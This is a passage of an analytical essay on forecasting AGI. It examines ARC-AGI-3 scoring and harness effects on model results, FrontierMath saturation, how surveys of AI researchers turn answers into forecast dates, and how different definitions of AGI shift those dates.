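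The first two versions also left out much of what people do when they learn. They supplied the examples and the goal was always the same, so test-takers never had to look for information or work out what to aim for. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, describes each version as a response to limitations revealed by progress on the previous one.

### Games without instructions

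ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games without instructions. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. A player might press a key, see a block move, and later discover that steering the block into a gap completes the level. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones.

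The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go," and tried not to copy existing games. They checked that random play would win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except on some introductory levels. Only 25 games are public. The other 110 are harder and use different mechanics, so that practice on the public games helps less.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is

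S = (h / a)²

with a cap slightly above 100 percent. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 percent. Later levels count more: in a game with six levels, the sixth has six times the weight of the first. Reasoning between moves is free. In the terms of Chollet's formula, the score measures experience inside the game, E, but ignores the knowledge a system brings with it, P. The designers rely on the games' novelty to keep P small, and outsiders who can't see a company's training data have no way to check that it is.

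The claim that people score 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 means that at least two people finished each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests in San Francisco with 458 members of the public, who received about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished. On the public games, which are the easier ones, only 145 of 342 attempts (42 percent) ended with all levels complete.

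The baseline h is the median among people who completed the level. On a hard level, this excludes everyone who gave up, so an AI that matches the baseline is playing as well as a fairly good player. The foundation originally used the second-best player as the baseline. It switched to the median soon after the launch because one lucky run could set an unreasonable standard. The change made the test slightly easier for AI.

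At the launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent, and models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored lower. The first level of a six-level game is worth 1/21 of the game's score, or 4.8 percent. A model would therefore score about 0.5 percent if it played the first level as well as a person in one game out of ten and accomplished nothing else. In *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, ddxgz reported that two newer models also scored below 1 percent that spring.

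These results don't measure the overall gap between AI and people, because the foundation looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* presents the games as a way to show that AI isn't yet as smart as people. The games do show that a gap exists, but a random sample of human tasks would have shown a much smaller one.

### One model, two scores

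Once the scores began to rise, they rose quickly. The table combines figures from the foundation's publications, including ARC Prize's *Results*, with Chollet's figures for the two oldest models.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | | |
| o3 | December 2024 | 75.7% | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | | 37.6% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | | | 0.5% |
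| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

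Astra has two scores because the foundation tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, carries its notes forward and passes on its actions. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. Between moves, the model loses its hidden reasoning and keeps only the notes it wrote. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves hidden reasoning between requests and condenses sessions that grow too long.

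ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much the test setup can affect a model's score. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness, at a cost of $26,098. With the adapter, it scored 99.9 percent at the "high" setting for $18,817, and 96.7 percent with reasoning effort set to "none". Poor memory between moves, rather than an inability to learn the games, therefore probably explains most of the points Astra lost in the standard harness.

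The two scores can easily mislead anyone comparing models. Astra's 99.9 percent circulated widely next to the 7.8 percent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had used the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet had made this mistake itself and gives the fair comparison as 62.7 against 7.8. That is still a very large improvement. Nobody knows how much better the March models would have done with their own memory features.

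Before the launch, the foundation had researchers build harnesses for three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The improvement came largely from human strategies that suited only some games. The foundation therefore announced that its official leaderboard would not use a harness, but it predicted that general ideas from them would eventually become part of the models companies sell.

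The Provider Adapter looks more like that second case. ARC Prize describes it as a way of managing memory, not as a source of advice about the games. A person playing a game doesn't forget her train of thought after every move, and a company that buys Astra can use the same features. The 99.9 percent score is thus the better estimate of what a working system can do, while the 62.7 percent score is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize now publishes both. Its list of results omits the harness used for November's near-perfect scores, but it gives 99.95 percent for the GPT-6 family, so it probably shows each model's best result.

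With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used an average of 51.7 percent fewer actions per level than the human baseline. Once a leading model understands how a game works, the foundation found, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI learned to finish the games. People are still much cheaper, since the human players received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, while each of the 55 games in the test cost about $340 with the adapter.

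### What the foundation said a pass would mean

ARC Prize called Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" and a step change in what leading models can do, but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI." The foundation explained that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world. Knoop wrote that evidence for calling Astra AGI was lacking, The Next Web reports. OpenAI's president, by contrast, had just announced an "AGI era."

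The post on Astra says the foundation stated clearly at the launch that saturating the benchmark, or scoring so high that it no longer separates the best systems, would not be "proof of achieving AGI." Neither ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) nor the technical paper contains those words, though the foundation may have said so elsewhere. The paper calls the gap between AI and people a moving target that requires new versions. It defines beating the test as matching human efficiency on average across private games that the system has never seen, but doesn't say what anyone should conclude when a system does that.

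The ARC Prize foundation made stronger claims elsewhere. It said on its website that people could declare that AGI had arrived once a system "matches the learning efficiency of humans." In its report on the human tests, it said that the world did not yet have AGI and called the data "the receipt." A reader who took those lines literally could fairly ask why Astra doesn't qualify. The best answer is that the foundation's formal definition requires a system to acquire *any* skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and Astra has shown this for only one family of games. Astra also falls short of Chollet's 2024 criterion, because Google researchers could still assemble hundreds of questions that are easy for people but that the best models don't answer consistently.

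The foundation kept its definition when a machine passed the test. But it had allowed slogans that treated the test and the definition as nearly the same thing, and it did not clearly write down how they differed until after the result.

Chollet said that progress was "twice as fast" as he had expected and moved his date for AGI earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese article that relies on the news site The Decoder. The article doesn't give his new date. He and his colleagues had written only that January that AGI still needed new ideas, such as a way to separate reasoning from knowledge. OpenAI hasn't published enough about Astra for outsiders to know whether the company found such an idea or improved existing methods.

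### How fast a hard test can saturate

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, shows how quickly a very hard benchmark may be solved, though it is not a test of general intelligence. Its problems are nearly all unpublished, and a computer can check the answers. The hardest set, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Epoch introduced it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, Astra solved 97.6 percent of a revised version, including the only remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

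ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years. Models passed 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2 about 16 months after its release. On ARC-AGI-3, they scored near zero in the spring and reached 99.9 percent by the fall, a little over five months after its launch. Forecasters shouldn't extrapolate a date for AGI from this trend, since each test covers only part of what people can do. But the trend is a good reason to distrust any argument that AGI must be decades away because models score near zero on a new benchmark.

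FrontierMath scores may reflect contamination, because OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and has had access to many of its problems. However, Epoch has kept some problems from the company, and a model that scores 97.6 percent can have failed few of those. A surer way to prevent contamination is to use problems that were still unsolved when training ended, because the training data cannot contain their solutions. Pixel Magazine reports that Astra solved two of 68 open problems in a newer benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, with computer-checked proofs.

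### What the ARC scores measure

Even a clean score may measure something other than what the benchmark's designers intended. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception rather than planning. A person sees a picture, while a program may receive a list of 4,096 numbers and have to work out that some of them form a wall. If that is the main obstacle, the low scores in March were a weaker measure of models' ability to explore and plan than the foundation believed. The technical paper rejects this explanation because Opus 4.6 could solve some games through the same interface once researchers supplied a strategy. This shows that the model could perceive those games well enough to solve them with help, but not how much better perception would have helped with the others.

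Psychologists also check construct validity by comparing a test with other measures of the same quality. Astra leads Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, by a clear margin. But on the Artificial Analysis index it scored 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, although it had scored eight times as high as Sol on the ARC-AGI-3 games. That score put it in third place, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). If ARC-AGI-3 measured general intelligence alone, such a large gain should also have appeared on the Artificial Analysis index, unless that index mostly rewards knowledge and coding skill that Sol already had.

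Still, the games in ARC-AGI-3 measure something that the older puzzles missed. Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, solves 96.5 percent of ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7 percent of ARC-AGI-2 but scores 2.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Repeating the earlier tests with harder graphics would probably not produce such a gap. The first two versions also had some value as predictors. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose with the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, when plain language models of any size still did badly on it, and those reasoning models went on to transform programming.

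### Telling an honest replacement from an evasive one

The foundation is already considering its next benchmark. Replacing a test is evasive only if the purpose is to avoid a conclusion that the old test supported, though critics of AI skepticism may see another excuse to put off recognizing AGI. Outsiders can check several things to help tell whether a replacement is evasive.

Before machines take a test, its designers should say what score counts as a pass and what a pass would show. Marcus and Miles Brundage did this when they set a pass mark for their ten tasks. The foundation defined a pass but didn't say what would follow from one. For its next test, it could say, for example, that a pass would show that AI can learn an unfamiliar office job in a week, but not whether it can do physical work.

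The foundation ran a public preview of ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2025, when models were still far from solving ARC-AGI-2, so high scores on ARC-AGI-2 can't have been its reason for inventing the games. It also based its complaint about the older puzzles on Gemini's knowledge of the colors rather than on the high scores themselves.

Benchmark designers should also run simple programs on their tests. The winner of the 2025 preview, a small network that learned which actions would change the screen, scored 12.58 percent on the hidden games by exploring as many actions as it could. No one would call it generally intelligent, so a score of 12 percent on those games is weak evidence of general intelligence. A score of 99 percent would be stronger evidence, unless someone found a narrow program that could match it.

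The test should also remain one that ordinary people can pass under the same conditions. ARC Prize says it is exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, but most people couldn't found a new field or improve an AI system. If a future version required either, a machine could fail it and still match people across a wide range of tasks. ARC Prize would then be testing for something higher than human-level intelligence.

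Chollet's criterion, that nobody can find tasks easy for people and hard for AI, is hard to confirm because someone can always search longer. The foundation could make it measurable by publishing how hard such tasks have become to find. It tested 414 candidate games on people before choosing the 135 in ARC-AGI-3. If its designers next time have to discard 95 of 100 ideas because a model solves them at first sight, the gap Chollet described will be nearly closed, even if every model fails a test built from the other five.

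## Surveys of AI researchers

Benchmarks measure what AI can do now, so forecasting AGI also requires a judgment about how quickly AI will gain the abilities it still lacks. Surveys collect that judgment from AI researchers. Both sides of the debate cite these surveys, and the largest one gives two very different dates, 2047 and 2116.

### The largest survey

In October 2023 Grace and colleagues tried to survey everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They collected about 21,800 names, found 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses (15 percent). A small trial had shown that more people responded when offered $50, so they offered everyone $50. They also kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views about the future of AI.

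Different respondents got different questions. The question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns every task, received 1,714 answers, and the one about full automation of labor (FAOL), which concerns every occupation, received 774. The team had asked nearly the same questions in 2016 and 2022.

| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
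|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

The date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving hardly changed in the six years before 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in a little over one year, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The 2022 survey covered only two of the six venues included in 2023, but researchers from those two venues gave answers in 2023 that were very similar to those of the whole group, so the shift probably reflects changed opinions rather than a different mix of respondents. Grace and colleagues published the final version of the 2023 survey paper in a journal in October 2025, so citing it by that date can make the answers look two years newer than they are.

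### How the answers become one date

Half of the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points, which gives a curve F(t) that climbs from zero toward 100 percent as the years pass. They then averaged the curves of all n respondents:

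F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The survey's "median" is the year in which this average reaches 50 percent, not the date given by the middle respondent. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95, 90, 40, 15 and 10 percent. The average is 50 percent, so the group's date is 2047, although three of the five think HLMI will probably not arrive by then.

Respondents who expect a very long wait have a large effect on the average forecast. Answers like "never" were entered as 100 million years. If 30 percent of respondents think full automation of labor (FAOL) is many centuries away or impossible, the average probability can't reach 50 percent until the year by which the other 70 percent give it, on average, about a 71 percent chance of having happened.

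The two ways of asking also gave different results. Researchers asked to name years gave HLMI even odds by 2040, 17 years after the survey. Those asked for probabilities by fixed years gave it even odds by 2057, 34 years after the survey. The versions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held about the same views. Someone who names 2040 as the even-odds year ought to give at least 50 percent when asked about 2043, but the second group's average for 2043 was below 50 percent. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate and gave them equal weight. The published forecast of 2047 is a compromise between the two.

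### Why two similar questions are 69 years apart

Respondents gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, but of full automation of labor (FAOL) only by 2116. The two dates should be roughly the same, because an occupation consists of tasks, and if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. The gap was even larger in the two earlier surveys.

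Grace and colleagues say they can't explain why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ, but they mention several differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing such a hard case may well lead people to expect full automation to take longer. After testing the questions on researchers, the team also suspects that the word "occupation" made some people think of physical work, or of when employers would replace workers, although the instructions said to consider only feasibility.

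Curve fitting may add to the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Their 10 percent dates are only ten years apart, and most of the difference appears further out, where many respondents were never asked about specific years. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of FAOL at 7 percent within 10 years, 13 percent within 20 and 30 percent within 50. A gamma curve fitted to those points reaches 50 percent around 2120, though she gave no estimate for a date that late. If her answers had been 10, 18 and 40 percent, the curve would have reached 50 percent around 2091. A fairly small disagreement about the next fifty years can therefore move the 50 percent date by decades.

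The team also asked people how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they began working in it, and projected that rate of progress forward. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This is only limited support for the earlier date, since each person judged one area of AI and not all human work.

When asked which occupations would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77) and health care (56). They seem to have thought work like their own would be especially hard to automate. AI has since improved fastest in mathematics and programming.

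Quoting only one of the two dates gives a misleading picture of what researchers think. For example, a reader commenting on the forum post *The case for AGI by 2030* cites 2116 to show that experts are far more conservative about AGI than company leaders. The same survey's HLMI date would have supported a much weaker claim.

### What the AAAI poll asked

The other widely quoted figure comes from a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, in which 76 percent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The poll was published with a report by 24 senior researchers (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 people who answered the poll, about 67 percent worked mainly in universities, 19 percent were in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students. The report's introduction doesn't say how many people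 AAAI invited, so readers can't work out a response rate.

The 76 percent is probably a share of fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions about. A little over 55 percent chose reasoning, and 31 percent chose robots and other embodied AI. Another theme, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, was chosen by 36 percent, and its chapter, chaired by Rodney Brooks, warns readers to keep this self-selection in mind. If between 31 and 55 percent also answered the questions on AGI, the 76 percent represents between about 110 and 200 people.

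The question was about a method and didn't mention a date. Suppose a researcher thinks scaling alone has a 20 percent chance of producing AGI by 2040 and that, if it doesn't, new ideas have a 50 percent chance of doing so by then. Her total is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 percent by 2040, yet she would still answer with the 76 percent. Another researcher could give the same answer because he thinks AGI is centuries away.

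Some respondents had a specific idea of what was missing. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic. Such methods have existed since the 1950s, so these researchers may have been waiting for a good combination of known techniques rather than a discovery. It is also unclear what "current approaches" covered, because reasoning models were just appearing when the society prepared its report, between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Respondents could reasonably disagree about whether reinforcement learning on checkable problems was part of scaling or something new.

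Several news outlets made the result sound broader or narrower than it was. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported that, according to the panel, the field is pursuing AGI "the wrong way." But researchers can doubt that scaling will be enough without thinking it is a mistake, since a successful system might need both scale and something else. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrowed the question to language models, although the question covered all current approaches.

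Such headlines do not show that researchers think AGI is impossible. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* reports that 82 percent of respondents thought AGI built by private companies should be publicly owned, and 70 percent opposed halting research on it, which suggests that they considered AGI possible. The survey report's chapter on embodied AI says there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to machines that act in the world as well as people do.

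### A panel that answers again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, questions the same people every month. Its first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), drew on 339 experts, many of whom don't build AI. The panel's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The panel also includes superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests.

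The most recent forecasts for AGI appear to come from Wave 8, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system may cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. This definition is easier to meet than that of HLMI in two ways, because it leaves out physical work and doesn't require the machine to be cheaper than human workers.

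The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. People who quote only the 2050 date leave out the 20 percent chance that the panel won't agree before 2100. Multiplying each probability by 0.8 to account for this gives about 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the chance reaches 50 percent around 2057. These figures are approximate because the medians come from separate questions.

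The range from 2039 to 2065 shows how unsure a typical expert is, not how much the experts disagree with one another. A question about AI's effect on society by 2040 gives some idea of the disagreement. Of the experts who had also answered it in 2025, 53 percent thought AI would most likely rank with electricity as a technology of the century, while the rest chose a higher or lower rank.

If the Forecasting Research Institute asks when a majority of its panel will agree that AGI exists, it can eventually check the answer. But the forecast then includes the delay between AGI and its recognition, which could be long if panelists raise their standards as machines improve. Questions about the panel's future views can also confuse readers. In an earlier wave, the institute asked what percentage of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios for 2030, then reported the answers as probabilities.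 But someone who expects 30 percent of the panel to pick the slow scenario answers "30" whether they are 51 or 99 percent sure. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that had announced the results.

Imagining the Digital Future's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence* reports a 2023 poll of 231 experts and analysts on whether scientists would agree by 2040 that AGI had been achieved. Of those polled, 45 percent thought this somewhat or very likely, and 49 percent thought it unlikely. The answers can't produce a median forecast, because "somewhat likely" could mean 55 percent to one person and 80 percent to another.

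### The best data are out of date

Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that the survey from 2023 was still the most recent large one, and no comparable survey seems to have appeared since. The panel's Wave 8 is newer but much smaller, and it closed before the most striking results of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes Wave 9, which covered catastrophes and cybercrime instead. As a result, nobody knows what a representative group of AI researchers thinks in December 2026.

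AI researchers would probably give earlier dates now than they did in 2023. Last time, a year of visible progress brought the HLMI date forward by 13 years, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that progress over the previous 18 months was faster than AI experts had expected. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that some experts now think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. But journalists tend to quote people who have changed their minds dramatically. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the panel's experts raised their average rating of AI's likely importance in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, which suggests that most experts change their views more slowly.

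### Who answers, and what they know

Only 15 percent of the researchers invited responded, so the views of the rest could change the result considerably. If respondents give HLMI an average chance of 50 percent by 2047 and everyone else would have said 30 percent, the average for the whole field is 33 percent. Grace and colleagues looked for such a bias and found none large enough to matter much. Only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people, so enthusiasts and alarmed critics evidently did not dominate the survey. However, this also means that most answers came from people who had given the question limited thought, which is a weakness of the survey.

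Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, while neither years in the field nor citation counts had a significant effect. If knowledge of AI determined the answers, one would expect experience to matter more than geography.

Incentives could bias the answers in either direction. Employees of AI companies may own shares that gain value when investors expect AGI soon. University researchers, who made up two thirds of AAAI's respondents, often can't afford to train the largest models and have reason to hope that progress will depend on other ideas. According to the society's report, funding collapsed several times after the field promised too much, and researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future. Anonymous surveys reduce the pressure to say what an employer or colleague wants to hear, but they don't remove the influence of beliefs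 held for an entire career.

Building AI is also different from forecasting it. A researcher who knows why one training run failed doesn't necessarily know how much money companies will spend on chips or how soon robots will become cheap. Grace and colleagues note that subject experts have often forecast poorly in other fields, and that the effect of question wording on their own results is a sign of unreliability. They hope that averaging many answers will cancel individual mistakes, but it cancels only those that people make independently, and AI researchers read the same papers and see the same product launches. If each person's date is typically off by 20 years and the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average will typically be off by about 10 years (20 × √0.25), however many people respond.

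In Wave 8, superforecasters and experts both gave AGI an 80 percent chance, and the superforecasters' median date, 2047, was only three years earlier than the experts'. Todd finds that superforecasters underestimated recent progress even more than AI experts did. Knowing the field therefore seems to have helped somewhat over 18 months, but nobody has tested whether it helps over twenty years.

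## How the choice of definition changes the forecast date

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it had achieved AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept," according to a report that Siegler quotes. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term," according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

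Two researchers objected to the claim in the same article. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said that no definition of AGI is stable enough for anyone to judge the claim. People can test Walsh's prediction, and Google researchers have since published hundreds of easy questions that the best models don't answer consistently. Testing can't resolve Johnson's objection until people agree on a definition.

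### Astra under five kinds of definition

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that Astra scored 72.6 percent on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, while its predecessor scored 65.7 percent and took nearly twice as long per task. Despite this advance, a later version of Astra fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. On this evidence, Astra doesn't meet the charter's definition, even if physical work is excluded.

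Johnson adds that wages, regulation and institutions determine which work is economically valuable. If nurses' pay doubled, nursing would become a larger share of valuable work, so a machine that can't nurse would be further from AGI without having changed.

Astra fails the survey definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by a wide margin, because HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It does best under François Chollet's definition, which is based on how efficiently a system learns. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on most levels of ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, but Chollet's definition covers any skill a person can acquire. The launch results provide no evidence on whether Astra meets definitions that require a mind. Nobody has published a score for Astra under definitions based on a list of mental abilities.

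### Levels of AGI

Setting several thresholds is one way to avoid arguing over a single one. In *Position* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed levels of AGI modeled on the levels of driving automation. A system's level depends on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it performs that well.

| Level | Performance on most non-physical tasks | Narrow system at this level | Older definition that fits |
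|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a 1971 language program | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Watson | Most definitions by AI researchers |
| 3. Expert | Better than 90 percent of skilled adults | Grammarly | |
| 4. Exceptional | Better than 99 percent of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | OpenAI's charter |
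| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | |

Morris and colleagues compare a system only with people who have the skill, so they would judge its Turkish against that of Turkish speakers. They leave out physical tasks but include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. They also count what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

In 2023, "Levels of AGI" put ChatGPT and its competitors at level 1. Astra is far above the median skilled adult in mathematics and programming, but level 2 requires at least median performance on most tasks, and the paper doesn't list the tasks. Astra could be at level 2 or higher if the tasks are exams and programming problems, but still at level 1 if they are ordinary office assignments.

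The levels help explain why people give such different dates. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of tasks, which is close to level 3, and the panel's median date for AGI was 2050. An expert could therefore believe that level 2 arrived in 2026 and still answer 2050. The paper matches OpenAI's charter to level 4, which is more debatable. The charter doesn't specify which humans a system must outperform, and if it means typical workers, level 2 would be closer.

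### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure AGI using ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of research on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability is worth 10 percentage points, and a system that matches a well-educated adult on all ten scores 100%.

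| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the score rose by about one point a month, and a straight line through the two totals would reach 100 in early 2029. But neither model earned any points for storing long-term memories, which includes remembering a user's corrections and applying them later. If that ability stays at zero, the total cannot exceed 90. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not have raised its score. Hendrycks and colleagues intended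 this, since they wanted to measure what educated people can typically do, not to predict automation.

Newer scores would be more useful than a line through two points, but in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still uses the 2025 scores.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets a system make up for having no long-term memory by being excellent at reading. He uses a family of averages instead:

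M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities, each out of 100. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lower values of p give low scores more weight. For two abilities with scores of 100 and 25, the result is 62.5 at p = 1, 50 as p approaches 0 (the geometric mean), and 40 at p = −1. Fourati averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27 to 7 percent and GPT-5's from 58 to 24 percent. The 58 is one point above the figure in the table.

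His objection is sound, but his numbers depend heavily on how he treats a zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces it with a tiny positive number and gets 16 percent for GPT-5. If he had used 1 percent instead, the geometric mean would have been about 39 percent. A test of long-term memory is probably not precise enough to justify choosing one replacement over the other.

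Definitions also differ on whether physical abilities count. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory areas of the theory, such as touch and movement. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory but gives sensory and motor abilities half the total weight. A system that scored 57 percent on the cognitive half and zero on the other would score less than 29 percent overall. Someone who extrapolates from 57 will expect AGI much sooner than someone who extrapolates from 24 or 29, even if they agree about what the system can do.

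### Why the last few tasks matter so much

An invented example shows how far a definition alone can move a date. Suppose the share of tasks that AI does at a human level follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4(t − 2028)))

The share s reaches 50 percent in 2028, and the rate of 0.4 a year sets how steeply it rises. Both numbers are made up for illustration. Solving for the year t gives

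t = 2028 + ln(s / (1 − s)) / 0.4

The curve passes 90 percent of tasks in about 2033, 99 percent in about 2039 and 99.9 percent in about 2045. Forecasters who agree on what AI will be able to do each year could still give dates up to twelve years apart, depending on which of these thresholds they require.

Near the top of the curve, reducing the number of remaining tasks by 90 percent takes almost six years. A definition that requires literally every task has no forecast date, because the curve never reaches 100 percent. Survey respondents have to decide how literally to take "every," which may contribute to the gap between their dates for HLMI and for full automation of labor.

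The definition matters less if progress is fast. Doubling the rate to 0.8 cuts the spread between the three dates to about six years. Real progress may also be less smooth than this curve. AI could get stuck at 95 percent because it lacks some ability, such as learning on the job, and then master most of the remaining tasks soon after someone discovers how to add that ability. In that case the 99 and 99.9 percent dates would be close together.

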